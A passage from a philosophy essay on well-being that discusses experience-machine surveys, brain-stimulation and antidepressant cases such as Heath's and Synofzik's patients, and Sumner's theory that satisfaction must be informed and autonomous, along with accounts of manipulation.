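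Weijers (2019) points out in *There's No Place Like Home* that whether this attachment is a bias may depend on what people are attached to. People who want to stay with their actual friends are right to refuse a machine that offers copies, but the machine can satisfy those who only want the experience of those friendships to continue. The real friends of the 68 per cent were out of reach whatever they chose, so they were not preferring false affection to true, and their choice doesn't show that they would be content in Town C.

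Weijers also looked for traits that predicted who would enter. In the first group, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested in virtual reality. He warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings likely.

### When the machine offers no extra pleasure

Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable than his real life, and Rowland thinks this undermines the use of the result to defend hedonism. A person can believe that contact with reality is good for Boris and still think a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. Suppose a student counts contact with reality as worth 20 units of well-being, and Boris would have 60 units of pleasure outside the machine and 100 inside. Though not a hedonist, the student would judge Boris better off in the machine, by 100 units to 80.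 If the machine offered only 60 units of pleasure, the same student would judge him better off outside it, by 80 to 60.

Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 online workers. Seventy-three (90 per cent) said he should choose the real life. The other eight chose the machine, but seven of them explained that they had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

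Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for Boris, but the survey did not offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this omission a mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland's partial reply is that respondents had to explain their choices, and most explanations treated reality as important in itself, while only one of the 73 respondents wrote that it made no difference. Rowland adds that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes. The freebie problem weakens this last point, because Boris gives up nothing by living in reality. The written explanations are therefore better evidence than the 90 per cent figure.

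Together, the two Boris surveys fit the view that most people give reality some weight, but not enough to outweigh a much more enjoyable life. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people respond to the machine by weighing payoffs and trade-offs in this way, rather than by reporting intuitions about what is good for a person. If so, we would expect their answers to change with the offer, and the changes need not be signs of bias.

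### From a machine to a pill

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences. Acceptance rose from 29 per cent for the machine to 53 per cent for the pill. It was 89 per cent for a second pill, which improved people's general functioning.

Part of the increase may come from familiarity, because people are used to taking pills but not to floating in a tank. But the first pill also changes what a person gives up. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it makes life feel much better without altering how the user perceives the world. Someone who takes it still talks to real friends and does a real job, though their feelings may no longer fit events. They might feel cheerful at a funeral, for instance. The pill therefore resembles the drug in Town B, whereas the machine is closer to the deception in Town C, so people who accept the pill have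 not agreed to live among false friends. The popularity of the functioning pill is compatible with any of the main theories, since people who function better usually enjoy their lives more, get more of what they want and achieve more.

In a study published in 2021, Kelly Inglis asked about a whole society in which everyone is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve. But a person might reject such a future because nobody in it would think or create anything, while accepting that each individual in it was doing well.

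### From survey answers to well-being

Surveys can establish how widely people share Nozick's reaction, which philosophers used to guess. But most of these figures come from students and online workers, who may not be representative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this objection misplaced, because De Brigard and Weijers only needed to show that answers to the thought experiment are unreliable. The defence works for that limited aim, but claims that people in general do, or do not, want contact with reality need a broader sample.

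Smith doubted that any survey could succeed, because a person ticking a box is not in the same state of mind as someone who really faces the choice. This would be a serious problem for predicting how many people would enter a real machine. It matters less for judging whether entering would be wise, because a calm reader may judge that better than a frightened one.

The wording of the question also limits what we can infer. De Brigard asked students what they would do, while Weijers and Rowland asked what was best for Boris, which is closer to a question about well-being. Even then, moral approval may affect the answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experimental evidence that laypeople do not sharply separate morality from well-being, and that their everyday idea of happiness is partly a value judgement. A single phrase in the question also changed answers about Kneer and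 Haybron's deceived man.

Asking about the principle directly does not solve the problem. Weijers has often asked people whether an event can make their lives worse if they never experience any of its effects. He reports that they answer confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs that never affects them. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could find support for either theory of well-being, depending on the question.

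Opinion may also change as virtual reality becomes more ordinary, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people might one day be willing to enter the machine. Their willingness alone would not make life inside any better for them. Likewise, a majority's preference for reality does not by itself show that reality is better for them, which limits what critics of hedonism can conclude from it. Silverstein and Nozick could both accept that Rowland's respondents sincerely valued reality for its own sake. Their rival explanations of that attitude predict the same answers, so a larger survey would not help us choose between them.

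## Pleasure produced by brain stimulation and drugs

Nobody has built an experience machine, but since the 1950s researchers have produced what looks like pleasure by passing a small current through the brain. Wireheading is the informal name for producing pleasure or reward this way, without the events that normally cause it. The animals and patients in this research actually received the current, while the people in the surveys only imagined a choice. Some of these subjects could also decide how much current they received. Their behaviour is relevant to Town B, where a drug makes people highly satisfied.

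### Rats with a pedal

In the early 1950s James Olds, who worked with Peter Milner at McGill University, was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain as it wandered about an open space. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then tested rats that could switch on the current themselves. A lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. The current was rewarding if a rat pressed the lever more while it worked, and punishing if the rat pressed it less. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods with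 no reward other than the current.

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) described a wider search with 76 electrodes spread across rats' midbrains and forebrains. Rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 of these points, avoided stimulation at 11, and were indifferent to it at 29. After exploring the box, rats pressed a pedal that delivered no stimulation about five times an hour or less. With the best-placed electrodes, they pressed the pedal up to 7,000 times an hour.

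To test whether the current had merely set off a compulsion in an animal shut in a small box, Olds made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. They learned the route almost as fast as hungry rats running for food, and by the end they ran just as fast. Their first run of the day, before any current could whet their appetite, took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. Olds also made rats cross a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats running for the current endured far more pain than rats running for food after a day without eating. A later review, *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022), notes that rats will pursue stimulation over food and water.

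Whether a rat becomes satiated with brain stimulation depends on where the electrode is. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a pedal for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day, and the same number of times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

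These experiments measure what a rat will do to get the current, but they do not show that the rat enjoys it, and a rat cannot tell us what it feels.

### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began stimulating patients' brains in the 1950s. He hoped to treat schizophrenia, which he took to be a disorder of emotion. Patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but the treatment did not work well, and infections and seizures were frequent at first, according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*.

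In 1963 Heath's group reported giving a 35-year-old man a lever and a button connected to electrodes in his brain. During the experiment they changed the strength of the current and which electrode each control activated. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses this experiment as a clear example of mind control. Heath's paper of the same year, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, describes two patients and reports that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, a finding that the more sensational accounts leave out.

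The most notorious experiment involved B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and suicidal depression. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*, Heath wanted to change the man's sexual orientation and described the attempt in two 1972 papers. Heath stimulated B-19's brain while he watched pornography and spent time with a prostitute. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation and confidence. We should be cautious about these reports, because a patient may tell his doctors what they hope to hear.

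According to proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018), Heath also gave LSD and the drug bulbocapnine to Black prisoners in Louisiana who did not know what they were taking, allegedly for a CIA programme. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) found that published accounts of Heath's brain stimulation work were nearly all favourable for almost twenty years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

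Better evidence that stimulation can feel good comes from surgeons who were not trying to produce pleasure. Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013), in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, produced orgasmic ecstasy in a patient who had electrodes implanted to investigate epilepsy. In *What's in a "smile?"*, a woman smiled on one side of her face and became euphoric whenever surgeons stimulated the region of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, on the opposite side. Both effects stopped when the stimulation did. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, recorded a similar lift in mood on video during treatment for Parkinson's disease. The pleasure in such cases seems real, but we can learn little about living with it from a few minutes in an operating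 theatre.

### Compulsive use by a patient at home

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who lived with an electrode in her thalamus, implanted to relieve chronic pain, and could adjust the current herself. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then demanded it back soon afterward. She also had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

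Portenoy and his colleagues concluded from a single case that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, the use of implanted electrodes to treat illness. One case can show that this happens, but not how often.

Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all agree that the woman was doing badly. Hedonists can point to her anxiety, desire theorists to her wish that someone would take the control away, and objective-list theorists to the loss of her family life. Her case therefore does not test hedonism in the way the experience machine does, though it is sometimes described as a real-life version of the machine.

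### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson offer an explanation for why someone would keep turning up a current that was making her miserable. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward or a reminder of it exerts on us. Most people treat the two as the same. Berridge and Robinson use quotation marks because they mean both words more narrowly than ordinary English does. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, ordinary wanting is a thought with a goal, such as wanting to visit Japan. "Wanting" is closer to craving, and a cue can trigger it whatever the person's considered goals are.

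The two usually go together, so to separate them experimenters have to change one and see whether the other follows. They can measure a rat's "wanting" by how hard it works for food. For "liking" they watch its face, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. The main tool has been dopamine, a chemical messenger that scientists long believed to be the source of pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) summarises the results:

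| What the experimenters did | Effort for food | "Liking" |
|---|---|---|
| Raised dopamine | Rats ran more eagerly, ate more and worked harder | No reliable change |
| Lowered or blocked dopamine | Animals worked less | No reliable change |
| Bred animals with extra dopamine receptors of one type | Animals worked less | Unchanged |

Pleasure seems to depend on a different and much smaller system. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), a review from the research group behind the distinction, describes a few small "hotspots" that can intensify the pleasure of a sweet taste. This circuit is easily disrupted, while the dopamine system is large and robust. The review suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

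Addiction is the clearest human case of wanting without pleasure. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes how "wanting" for a drug can stay extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even when the addict recognises the harm it does. Heath's patients who pressed for reasons other than pleasure fit the same pattern. The rat evidence is less direct, because the facial reactions that show how good sugar tastes to a rat may not show how electrical stimulation feels. Olds's rats may therefore have felt pleasure, but their 7,000 presses an hour do not prove it.

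An electrode or drug that acted only on "wanting" would make people seek it eagerly without giving them any satisfaction, so eager seeking is not enough to show that people are satisfied. Hedonists would have no reason to recommend such a device or drug, but desire theorists would have to decide whether a craving is the kind of desire whose fulfilment is good for people. Parfit's imagined injection, which gives no pleasure but creates an overwhelming desire for the next dose, fairly closely resembles late addiction, so desire theorists have a more pressing need to explain why such desires should not count. They could appeal to global desires, as Parfit did, or exclude cravings that people do not endorse.

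### A patient who asked to be happier

In other cases the stimulation plainly did produce a good feeling, and the patient asked to keep it. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and his symptoms had improved. When he came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, gives the results:

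| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | About normal | About normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man said he felt fine but would like to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man accepted the decision, came back for a few check-ups and then disappeared.

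Synofzik told the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, because moods should be free to rise and fall and good events should feel good. Synofzik and two co-authors added in their article that doctors have no duty to go beyond a therapeutic level at a patient's request, just as patients do not set their own pacemakers. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat but everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the comparison is weak. A pacemaker has a correct setting that the patient cannot feel, whereas Synofzik had only the patient's own ratings to guide the choice of 3 volts.

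The authors did not think that raising someone's happiness in this way was wrong in itself. They objected that nobody had shown it would benefit the person and that it is expensive, at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. The objection about cost is weak here, since the man already had the implant and a higher voltage would mainly have drained a $5,000 battery sooner. The lack of evidence is a more serious objection. He had felt wonderful at 4 volts for a short time in a clinic, but at 5 volts most of his anxiety had returned.

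Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a patient of the Dutch psychiatrist Damiaan Denys. Brain stimulation did not improve the young woman's compulsions, but she suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave the settings alone. He replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

Schermer doubts that the aims of medicine settle the matter. If health means normal functioning, making a patient happier without relieving symptoms is outside a doctor's job. But the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as the ability to achieve one's vital goals, and happiness could easily be one of them. Schermer thinks doctors may still decline, because their skills are scarce and because a patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't include a right to demand it.

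Schermer also asks whether the woman was better off. She suggests that happiness is meaningful if it has a reason and not merely a cause, and this woman's happiness had no connection to her circumstances. If her compulsions still kept her from work and friendship, her life had perhaps not improved. Schermer applies Sumner's view that satisfaction must be informed and the person's own. She thinks the woman would probably conclude that the current did not make her life more satisfying once she understood that it was causing her mood and that her compulsions remained. Yet the woman presumably knew both things when she asked Denys to leave the device on. Schermer does allow that the woman might reasonably prefer artificial happiness to being ill and miserable, and that it would then improve her well-being.

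### Adding happiness or removing an obstacle

Some doctors stimulate the brain to improve mood without trying to add pleasure. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats severe depression by stimulating area 25, a small part of the cortex that she found to be overactive in depressed people. Her first patient, in 2003, felt a sudden calm that she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring, and it vanished when the current stopped. Lasting improvement came gradually in Mayberg's patients and did not involve euphoria. Mayberg compares the treatment to taking a foot off the brake. One patient with a past alcohol problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that the treatment would not have that effect.

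Schlaepfer, who treats patients by stimulating the brain's reward system, believes that the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom of depression and that the other symptoms, including psychological pain, are added to it. Mayberg fears that people treated this way will demand more and more current. Schlaepfer answers that he has never seen hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood, in the patients he stimulates at one site in that system, and that too much current gives them at worst a tingling like that of too much coffee. Their disagreement is partly about what depression is, but it also bears on whether the patient's happiness is their own. An improved mood seems to be the patient's own if treatment removes an obstacle, but it may seem to be a product of the device if treatment adds a good feeling.

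Philosophers and psychiatrists have argued about antidepressants in similar terms since the psychiatrist Peter Kramer published *Listening to Prozac* in 1993. Kramer described Tess, who had suffered child abuse and long depression. On Prozac she found her work more satisfying and got on better with other people. She stopped after nine months and stayed well for a time, but eight months later she told Kramer she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself". If we take her at her word, the drug had revealed who she was. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* contrasts this with the intuition that a state produced by medication cannot be the authentic one. The worry extends beyond mood to character, because Prozac can make people more outgoing, confident or decisive as well as less sad (*Losing Meaning*, 2021).

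The US President's Council on Bioethics feared that easing suffering with drugs might falsify people's view of the world and undermine their "true identity". *The Medicalization of Love* replies that couples also change their brain chemistry when they share an adventure or go to therapy, and nobody thinks this makes them less authentic. This shows that a chemical cause is not enough to make a feeling false. But it doesn't address the Council's worry about a false view of the world, because couples in therapy usually learn more about their relationship, while a pill may make them feel closer without teaching them anything.

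In *Is It Ethical to Use Enhancement Technologies* (2004), the bioethicist Carl Elliott argues that drug companies exploit the blurred line between treatment and enhancement, and sell drugs by promoting newly discovered or neglected disorders. Elliott has also argued that some unhappiness is alienation, a fitting response to a life that does not suit the person. On this view, an antidepressant is dangerous less because it might replace someone's personality than because it might make a bad situation bearable and so take away the reason to change it.

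David DeGrazia's answer doesn't require finding a true self. On the account that Schermer takes from him and others, a new trait is a person's own if she knows how it came about, approves of it, and didn't acquire it through force or hidden manipulation. This account relies on her judgment after the change, whereas the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel and his co-authors require her approval beforehand. The timing matters because a drug that makes people feel better about everything may also make them view the drug itself more favorably.

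Tess said "I'm not myself" while she was off Prozac, so her approval of the medicated state could not have been an immediate effect of the drug. Denys's patient, however, made her request while the current was on. Doctors could have switched the stimulation off and compared what she wanted in each state. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), a review of ten years of research on the ethics of these treatments, contrasts stimulation with older operations such as lobotomy, whose effects surgeons could not undo.

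### Could a drug keep Town B content?

There is better evidence for lasting relief from depression than for lasting elation. Tess, like Mayberg's patients, improved for months or longer, and the improvement didn't depend on a constant high. But they were all ill to begin with, so their cases show little about what a drug would do for a town of healthy people. Stein (2012), in *Psychopharmacological enhancement*, considers drugs justified for serious psychiatric disorders, but thinks that for milder troubles we have to weigh facts that are often sparse.

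Electrodes are an unlikely way to produce Town B, and a pill would be far easier to distribute. At Frank's prices, implants for 10,000 residents would cost between $700 million and $1.2 billion, excluding battery replacements. Each resident would also need individual adjustment, since a single volt separated bliss from anxiety in Synofzik's patient. *Neurorights in History* reports that the psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who reviewed the field in 1973, considered the use of brain stimulation to control people a "very remote possibility".

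Even if everyone in Town B queued for the pill each morning, that would be poor evidence that they were satisfied, because people would also queue if they craved it. Their ratings of 9 out of 10 are better evidence, but a survey taken only while people are on the drug doesn't show whether they would endorse that life when off it. Researchers could ask some residents to stop taking the pill long enough to be surveyed off it as well. They could also ask whether residents had ever tried to quit, and watch for the kind of neglect Portenoy's patient showed.

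Suppose Town B passes all these tests. The drug is safe and does not wear off, nobody craves it, and people who stop taking it calmly say they preferred life on it. Hedonists would have no complaint if life there felt as good as life in Town A. But Synofzik's worry about moods that no longer respond to events could still apply. If a resident's happiness stays at 10 whatever happens, it will not change when a friend recovers from illness or dies. A hedonist would count the absence of grief as a clear gain. Someone who thinks grief is part of caring about a friend would say the resident has lost something. We cannot settle this disagreement with a brain scan or a questionnaire.

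## Whether satisfaction must be informed and autonomous

A critic who thinks that the people of Town B have lost something can argue that satisfaction is good for people only under certain conditions, without relying on a list of goods that everyone must have. Sumner developed such a theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), and Schermer applied it to the woman who felt happy while the current was on. According to Sumner, well-being is authentic happiness, and happiness is authentic when it is informed and autonomous.

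### Sumner's two conditions

Sumner uses "happiness" to mean satisfaction with one's life, both judged and felt. As Hawkins explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008), a person judges her life by her own standards. Sumner had already argued in 1992 that hedonism takes away people's authority to set these standards, because it implies that a woman who cares whether her friends are sincere ought to be indifferent.

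The information condition is meant to protect the same authority. A woman who is wrong about her marriage endorses a life she doesn't have, so her endorsement may not reflect her priorities. Sumner restricts the condition to "sectors of her life which clearly matter to her" (quoted in Petersen 2008, *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*).

Nobody knows everything about even those parts of life, so Sumner had to decide how much information is enough. He held that a person knows enough when no further information would change her evaluation of her life. He rejected a stricter rule requiring justified beliefs, because it would set how much people's ignorance should matter to them. "But that is for them to decide," he wrote, in a passage that *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) quotes. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his great-grandfather built the house he lives in.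 The mistake does not affect his well-being if he would not care about the truth, but it may if living in the family house is the centre of his life.

When the deceived businessman learns that his family and colleagues deceived him, he may say that his life was a farce and did not go well, or that they cheated him but it was a great life anyway. Sumner thought that neither answer is right for everyone, and that whichever one the businessman gives determines how well he was doing.

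Sumner added the autonomy condition to handle the case of people whose circumstances have taught them to expect very little. They may have all the facts, but he thought they had "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". On his view, satisfaction counts only if the standards behind it do not come from something like indoctrination or exploitation. He did not commit to an exact account of autonomy.

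Both conditions apply only to those capable of meeting them. For infants and animals, enjoyment and suffering are enough to determine welfare. Sumner would have us take an adult's word about how her life is going unless we have evidence that she is uninformed or lacks autonomy. A researcher therefore needs a specific reason to discount a satisfaction score.

### Drugs, deception and persuasion

Town C is the easiest to assess. Suppose 100 residents rate their lives at 9, but if they learned what their neighbours really thought of them, 70 would lower the rating to 4 and 30 would keep it at 9. If we replace each rating with the informed one, the average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. We would have to let the first shock pass before asking, since people may rate everything low just after terrible news. The neighbours dislike the 30 as much as the 70, yet on Sumner's theory the 30 are doing much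 better. An objective-list theorist will find that hard to accept, but Sumner intended well-being to vary with what people care about.

The residents of Town B know that they take a drug, but if the pill makes them cheerful about any news, including news about the pill, they would satisfy the information condition whatever the facts were. Surveying them while they are off the drug would avoid this problem. Otherwise, whether their satisfaction counts depends on the autonomy condition. Residents who chose the pill freely and still judge their lives by their old standards seem to satisfy it. They would not satisfy it if the town council had secretly put the drug in the water and it had lowered their standards.

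People in Town D may be informed, knowing exactly which jobs and friendships they lack, and no longer mind. Whether their satisfaction counts then depends entirely on how they were persuaded, and so on the notion that Sumner left undefined.

### Does happiness lose its value because of its source?

Petersen thinks both conditions are doubtful, and his best counterexample to the information condition is a hospital visit. You have time to see only one of two dying acquaintances. You dislike A, but if you visit him, he will believe you came out of affection and will be very happy. If he knew the truth, he would say the visit had done him no good. B already knows you dislike him, and a visit would make him only slightly better off. Sumner also held that well-being is the only thing that matters morally. Combined with the information condition, this view implies that you should consider only the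 small benefit to B and ignore A's happiness, which Petersen finds wrong.

One reply is to discount A's happiness instead of ignoring it. Suppose the visit would give A 10 units of happiness and B 1 unit. If uninformed happiness counts for half, A gains 5 units of well-being and you should visit him. Petersen notes that Sumner mentioned this possibility. But discounting means giving up the claim that happiness has to be informed to count at all. It also requires a discount rate, and Sumner's theory gives no basis for choosing one. If we treat the ratings as amounts of well-being, a discount of 10 per cent would leave a deceived resident of Town C at 8.1, ahead of an undeceived person who rates her life at 8. A discount of 50 per cent would leave the resident at 4.5.

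A second reply is that the source of a feeling matters only when the feeling is about something. In his 1992 article, Sumner distinguished physical pleasures, which we like because of how they feel, from enjoyments such as walking with a lover, which feel good because we already value the lover. He thought hedonism was right about physical pleasures. A hot bath is just as good for you if you are wrong about who ran it. But being satisfied with your marriage is a judgement about your marriage, and it loses its authority if the marriage is not as you suppose. If this is right, the warm mood that the drug produces in Town B may keep its value, but the residents' rating of 9 needs checking because it is a judgement about their lives.

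The second reply is less convincing for suffering. Petersen imagines a stranger who holds a toy gun to your head, counts to ten, and walks away. You think the gun is real, so your terror depends on a false belief. Petersen argues that on Sumner's theory, we cannot say you were badly off in those ten seconds until you have learned the truth and decided for yourself. Most people would say you were, whatever you later decide. A defender of Sumner could require only satisfaction to be informed, but would then have to explain why satisfaction based on a false belief doesn't count when suffering based on one does.

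### How much authority people have over their own well-being

Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, distinguishes extreme from moderate subjectivism and argues that Sumner's account of authenticity leads him to an extreme version. Under the information condition, for example, each person decides how much her own ignorance matters, so the condition provides no independent check on her judgement. If a resident of Town C decides that it was unimportant that everyone she loved was lying to her, we cannot use the condition to show that she is mistaken.

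People can also change their minds more than once. Petersen imagines someone who is happy but deceived in one period of her life, later decides that those years did not go well, and later still, after her values change, decides that they did. She is informed and autonomous both times she judges them. If her latest judgment always settles the matter, how well those years went can change decades after they end. Otherwise, Sumner's theory needs a rule for choosing between the two judgments, which it currently lacks.

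Sumner could accept much of this criticism. He described the individual as "sovereign over her well-being", and sovereignty includes deciding which mistakes matter. A more moderate theory might hold that a false belief about whether a person's family loves them always disqualifies their satisfaction. But this would override the judgment of someone like Victor, who understands the experience machine and wants only the experience of being loved. Sumner also argued against objective standards of this sort. He held that a standard drawn from morality or human excellence leaves open whether the life is good for the person, and that a standard requiring only that the life be good for the person is circular. Neera Badhwar, in *Happiness: From Subjectivity to Objectivity*, contends that these arguments fail.

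Bognar points out that his view, if right, also affects how well-being is measured. To learn how well the people of Town C are doing, a researcher would need to know how satisfied each resident is now and what each would think of facts that most of them have never considered. Telling residents the truth as part of a survey would change the town being studied.

### Endorsing a desire, and how the desire arose

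The autonomy condition might seem to offer the independent check that the information condition lacks. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of explanation for what makes a desire or value a person's own.

On structural accounts, whether a person is autonomous depends on how her attitudes fit together now. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about other desires, such as wanting not to be moved by the craving. A smoker who wishes she did not want to smoke is at odds with her own desire, while one who is glad to have that desire is not. Frankfurt was describing freedom of the will, and other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar account of autonomy,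 in which people identify with the desires that move them. He later dropped that requirement and held that autonomy involves, among other things, being able to ask whether one identifies with those desires.

On historical accounts, whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it arose. In John Christman's test, as Hawkins describes it, we first ask whether a person acquired a value in conditions that made reflection impossible. If she could reflect, we ask whether she would have resisted acquiring the value had she paid attention to the process. If she could not, we ask whether she would have resisted in conditions that allowed her to reflect. The value is her own only if she would not have resisted. Hawkins reports that Sumner found this the most promising approach.

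A case from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) separates the two kinds of account. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because, after years of reflection, she values philosophy above almost everything. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, equally carefully, that other things matter more. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her competing values with Ann's.

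| | Ann | Beth after the brainwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to spend her life on philosophy | Yes | Yes |
| Is glad to have this desire | Yes | Yes |
| Finds on reflection that it fits her other values | Yes | Yes |
| Acquired her values through | Years of reflection | Secret brainwashing |

A purely structural account has to treat the two women alike, because they differ only in the last row. Adding a third level, at which Beth approves of being glad, does not help, since the brainwashers can implant that too. On a historical account, we can say that Beth's values are not her own, because she would have resisted had she known what the dean was doing. Dworkin saw the problem, and his early account required that a person's identification with her desires not result from manipulation or deception, but this is a historical requirement.

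Frankfurt accepted the structural verdict, at least about responsibility. He held that if a person identifies with the desires she acts on, it does not matter how she came to have them. This view seems more plausible if we suppose that Beth works happily for thirty years and has many chances to reconsider. Eventually it becomes hard to deny that her satisfaction is her own rather than part of the dean's project. A historical theorist can answer that her later reflection gives her values a new and better history, but she did all that reflecting with the values the brainwashers gave her.

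The verdict on Town D depends on which of the two kinds of account we accept. If the persuasion was thorough, the residents want modest lives, are glad that they do, and feel no conflict about it, so any reason to doubt that their satisfaction is their own must come from how they were persuaded.

### What separates education from manipulation

If how people acquired their values affects whether their satisfaction counts, we need to know which ways of acquiring them are bad. Parents, teachers, friends and books shape everyone's values, and Sumner acknowledged that we cannot treat a value as alien merely because a person got it from someone else. If influence alone made satisfaction inauthentic, nobody's satisfaction would count, including that of the people in Town A.

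**Engaging reasons.** The most natural proposal, that a teacher gives people reasons while a manipulator gets round their reasoning, has two problems. First, manipulators can use reasons too. A candidate with no religious beliefs might quote scripture to devout voters so that they will think he shares their values and vote for him. His plan works only because they reason sensibly from what he tells them. Similarly, the persuader in Town D might present only true evidence that ambition makes people miserable, and leave out all the evidence to the contrary. Second, the proposal would count some ordinary upbringing as manipulation. Small children learn to share their toys through praise, imitation and habit, long before they can assess an argument for generosity, and few people think this makes their later kindness inauthentic.

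**Transparency.** Concealment explains what is wrong with the dean's scheme, but an influence can be manipulative even when its target can see it at work. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Irving makes it clear to Tonya that he will sulk or end their friendship unless she does as he wants. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes accounts on which manipulation must be hidden as crippled by counterexamples. Hidden influence can also be innocent. A father who plays shop with his daughter to teach her arithmetic does not have to announce his purpose.

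**Rejecting the process on learning of it.** Christman's test avoids some of these difficulties because it relies on the person's own judgement. Hawkins gives a supporting example from Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), in which custom forces Hindu widows in the 1930s to live apart in poverty. Shakuntala, one of the widows, accepts this as a religious duty until a young man tells her that families invented the rules to save money on feeding them. The thought shocks her, and by the end of the film she is helping a child widow escape.

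But someone who trusts the people influencing her may see nothing to resist. Hawkins imagines a girl whose loving parents raise her to believe that women should be subservient. They forbid her to speak to neighbours who think otherwise, and send her to a school that teaches subservience every day and severely punishes girls who think independently. Even if the girl had reflected on all this, she might not have resisted, because she trusted her parents and had no prior belief that one-sided teaching is suspect. Readers who expect her to resist are assuming she shares their commitment to open inquiry. On Christman's test her values are her own, so on Sumner's theory her later satisfaction with a subservient life could count in full.

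The test can also go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a bigoted man slowly loses his prejudice through friendship with a new neighbour. He would have ended the friendship if he had noticed at the start what it was doing to him, so the test implies that his tolerance is not his own. We could instead ask him now, when he is grateful for the change, but then we would also have to ask Beth now, and the brainwashers could easily have made her grateful too. Christman's later version depends on whether the person feels alienated from the value in view of its history. It works better for a pianist who loves the piano but hates the way a cruel teacher made him practise, but it doesn't help with Beth if she feels no alienation.

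As Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's version of the view that manipulation is trickery defines it by the influencer's intentions. A manipulator tries to instil attitudes that he regards as faulty, while a teacher tries to lead people towards what she thinks is right. This may well be a good account of who deserves blame, but it is less useful for judging well-being. The girl's parents sincerely believe in subservience, so on this account they are not manipulating her. Yet her standards are no more her own than if her parents had taught her the same things without believing them.

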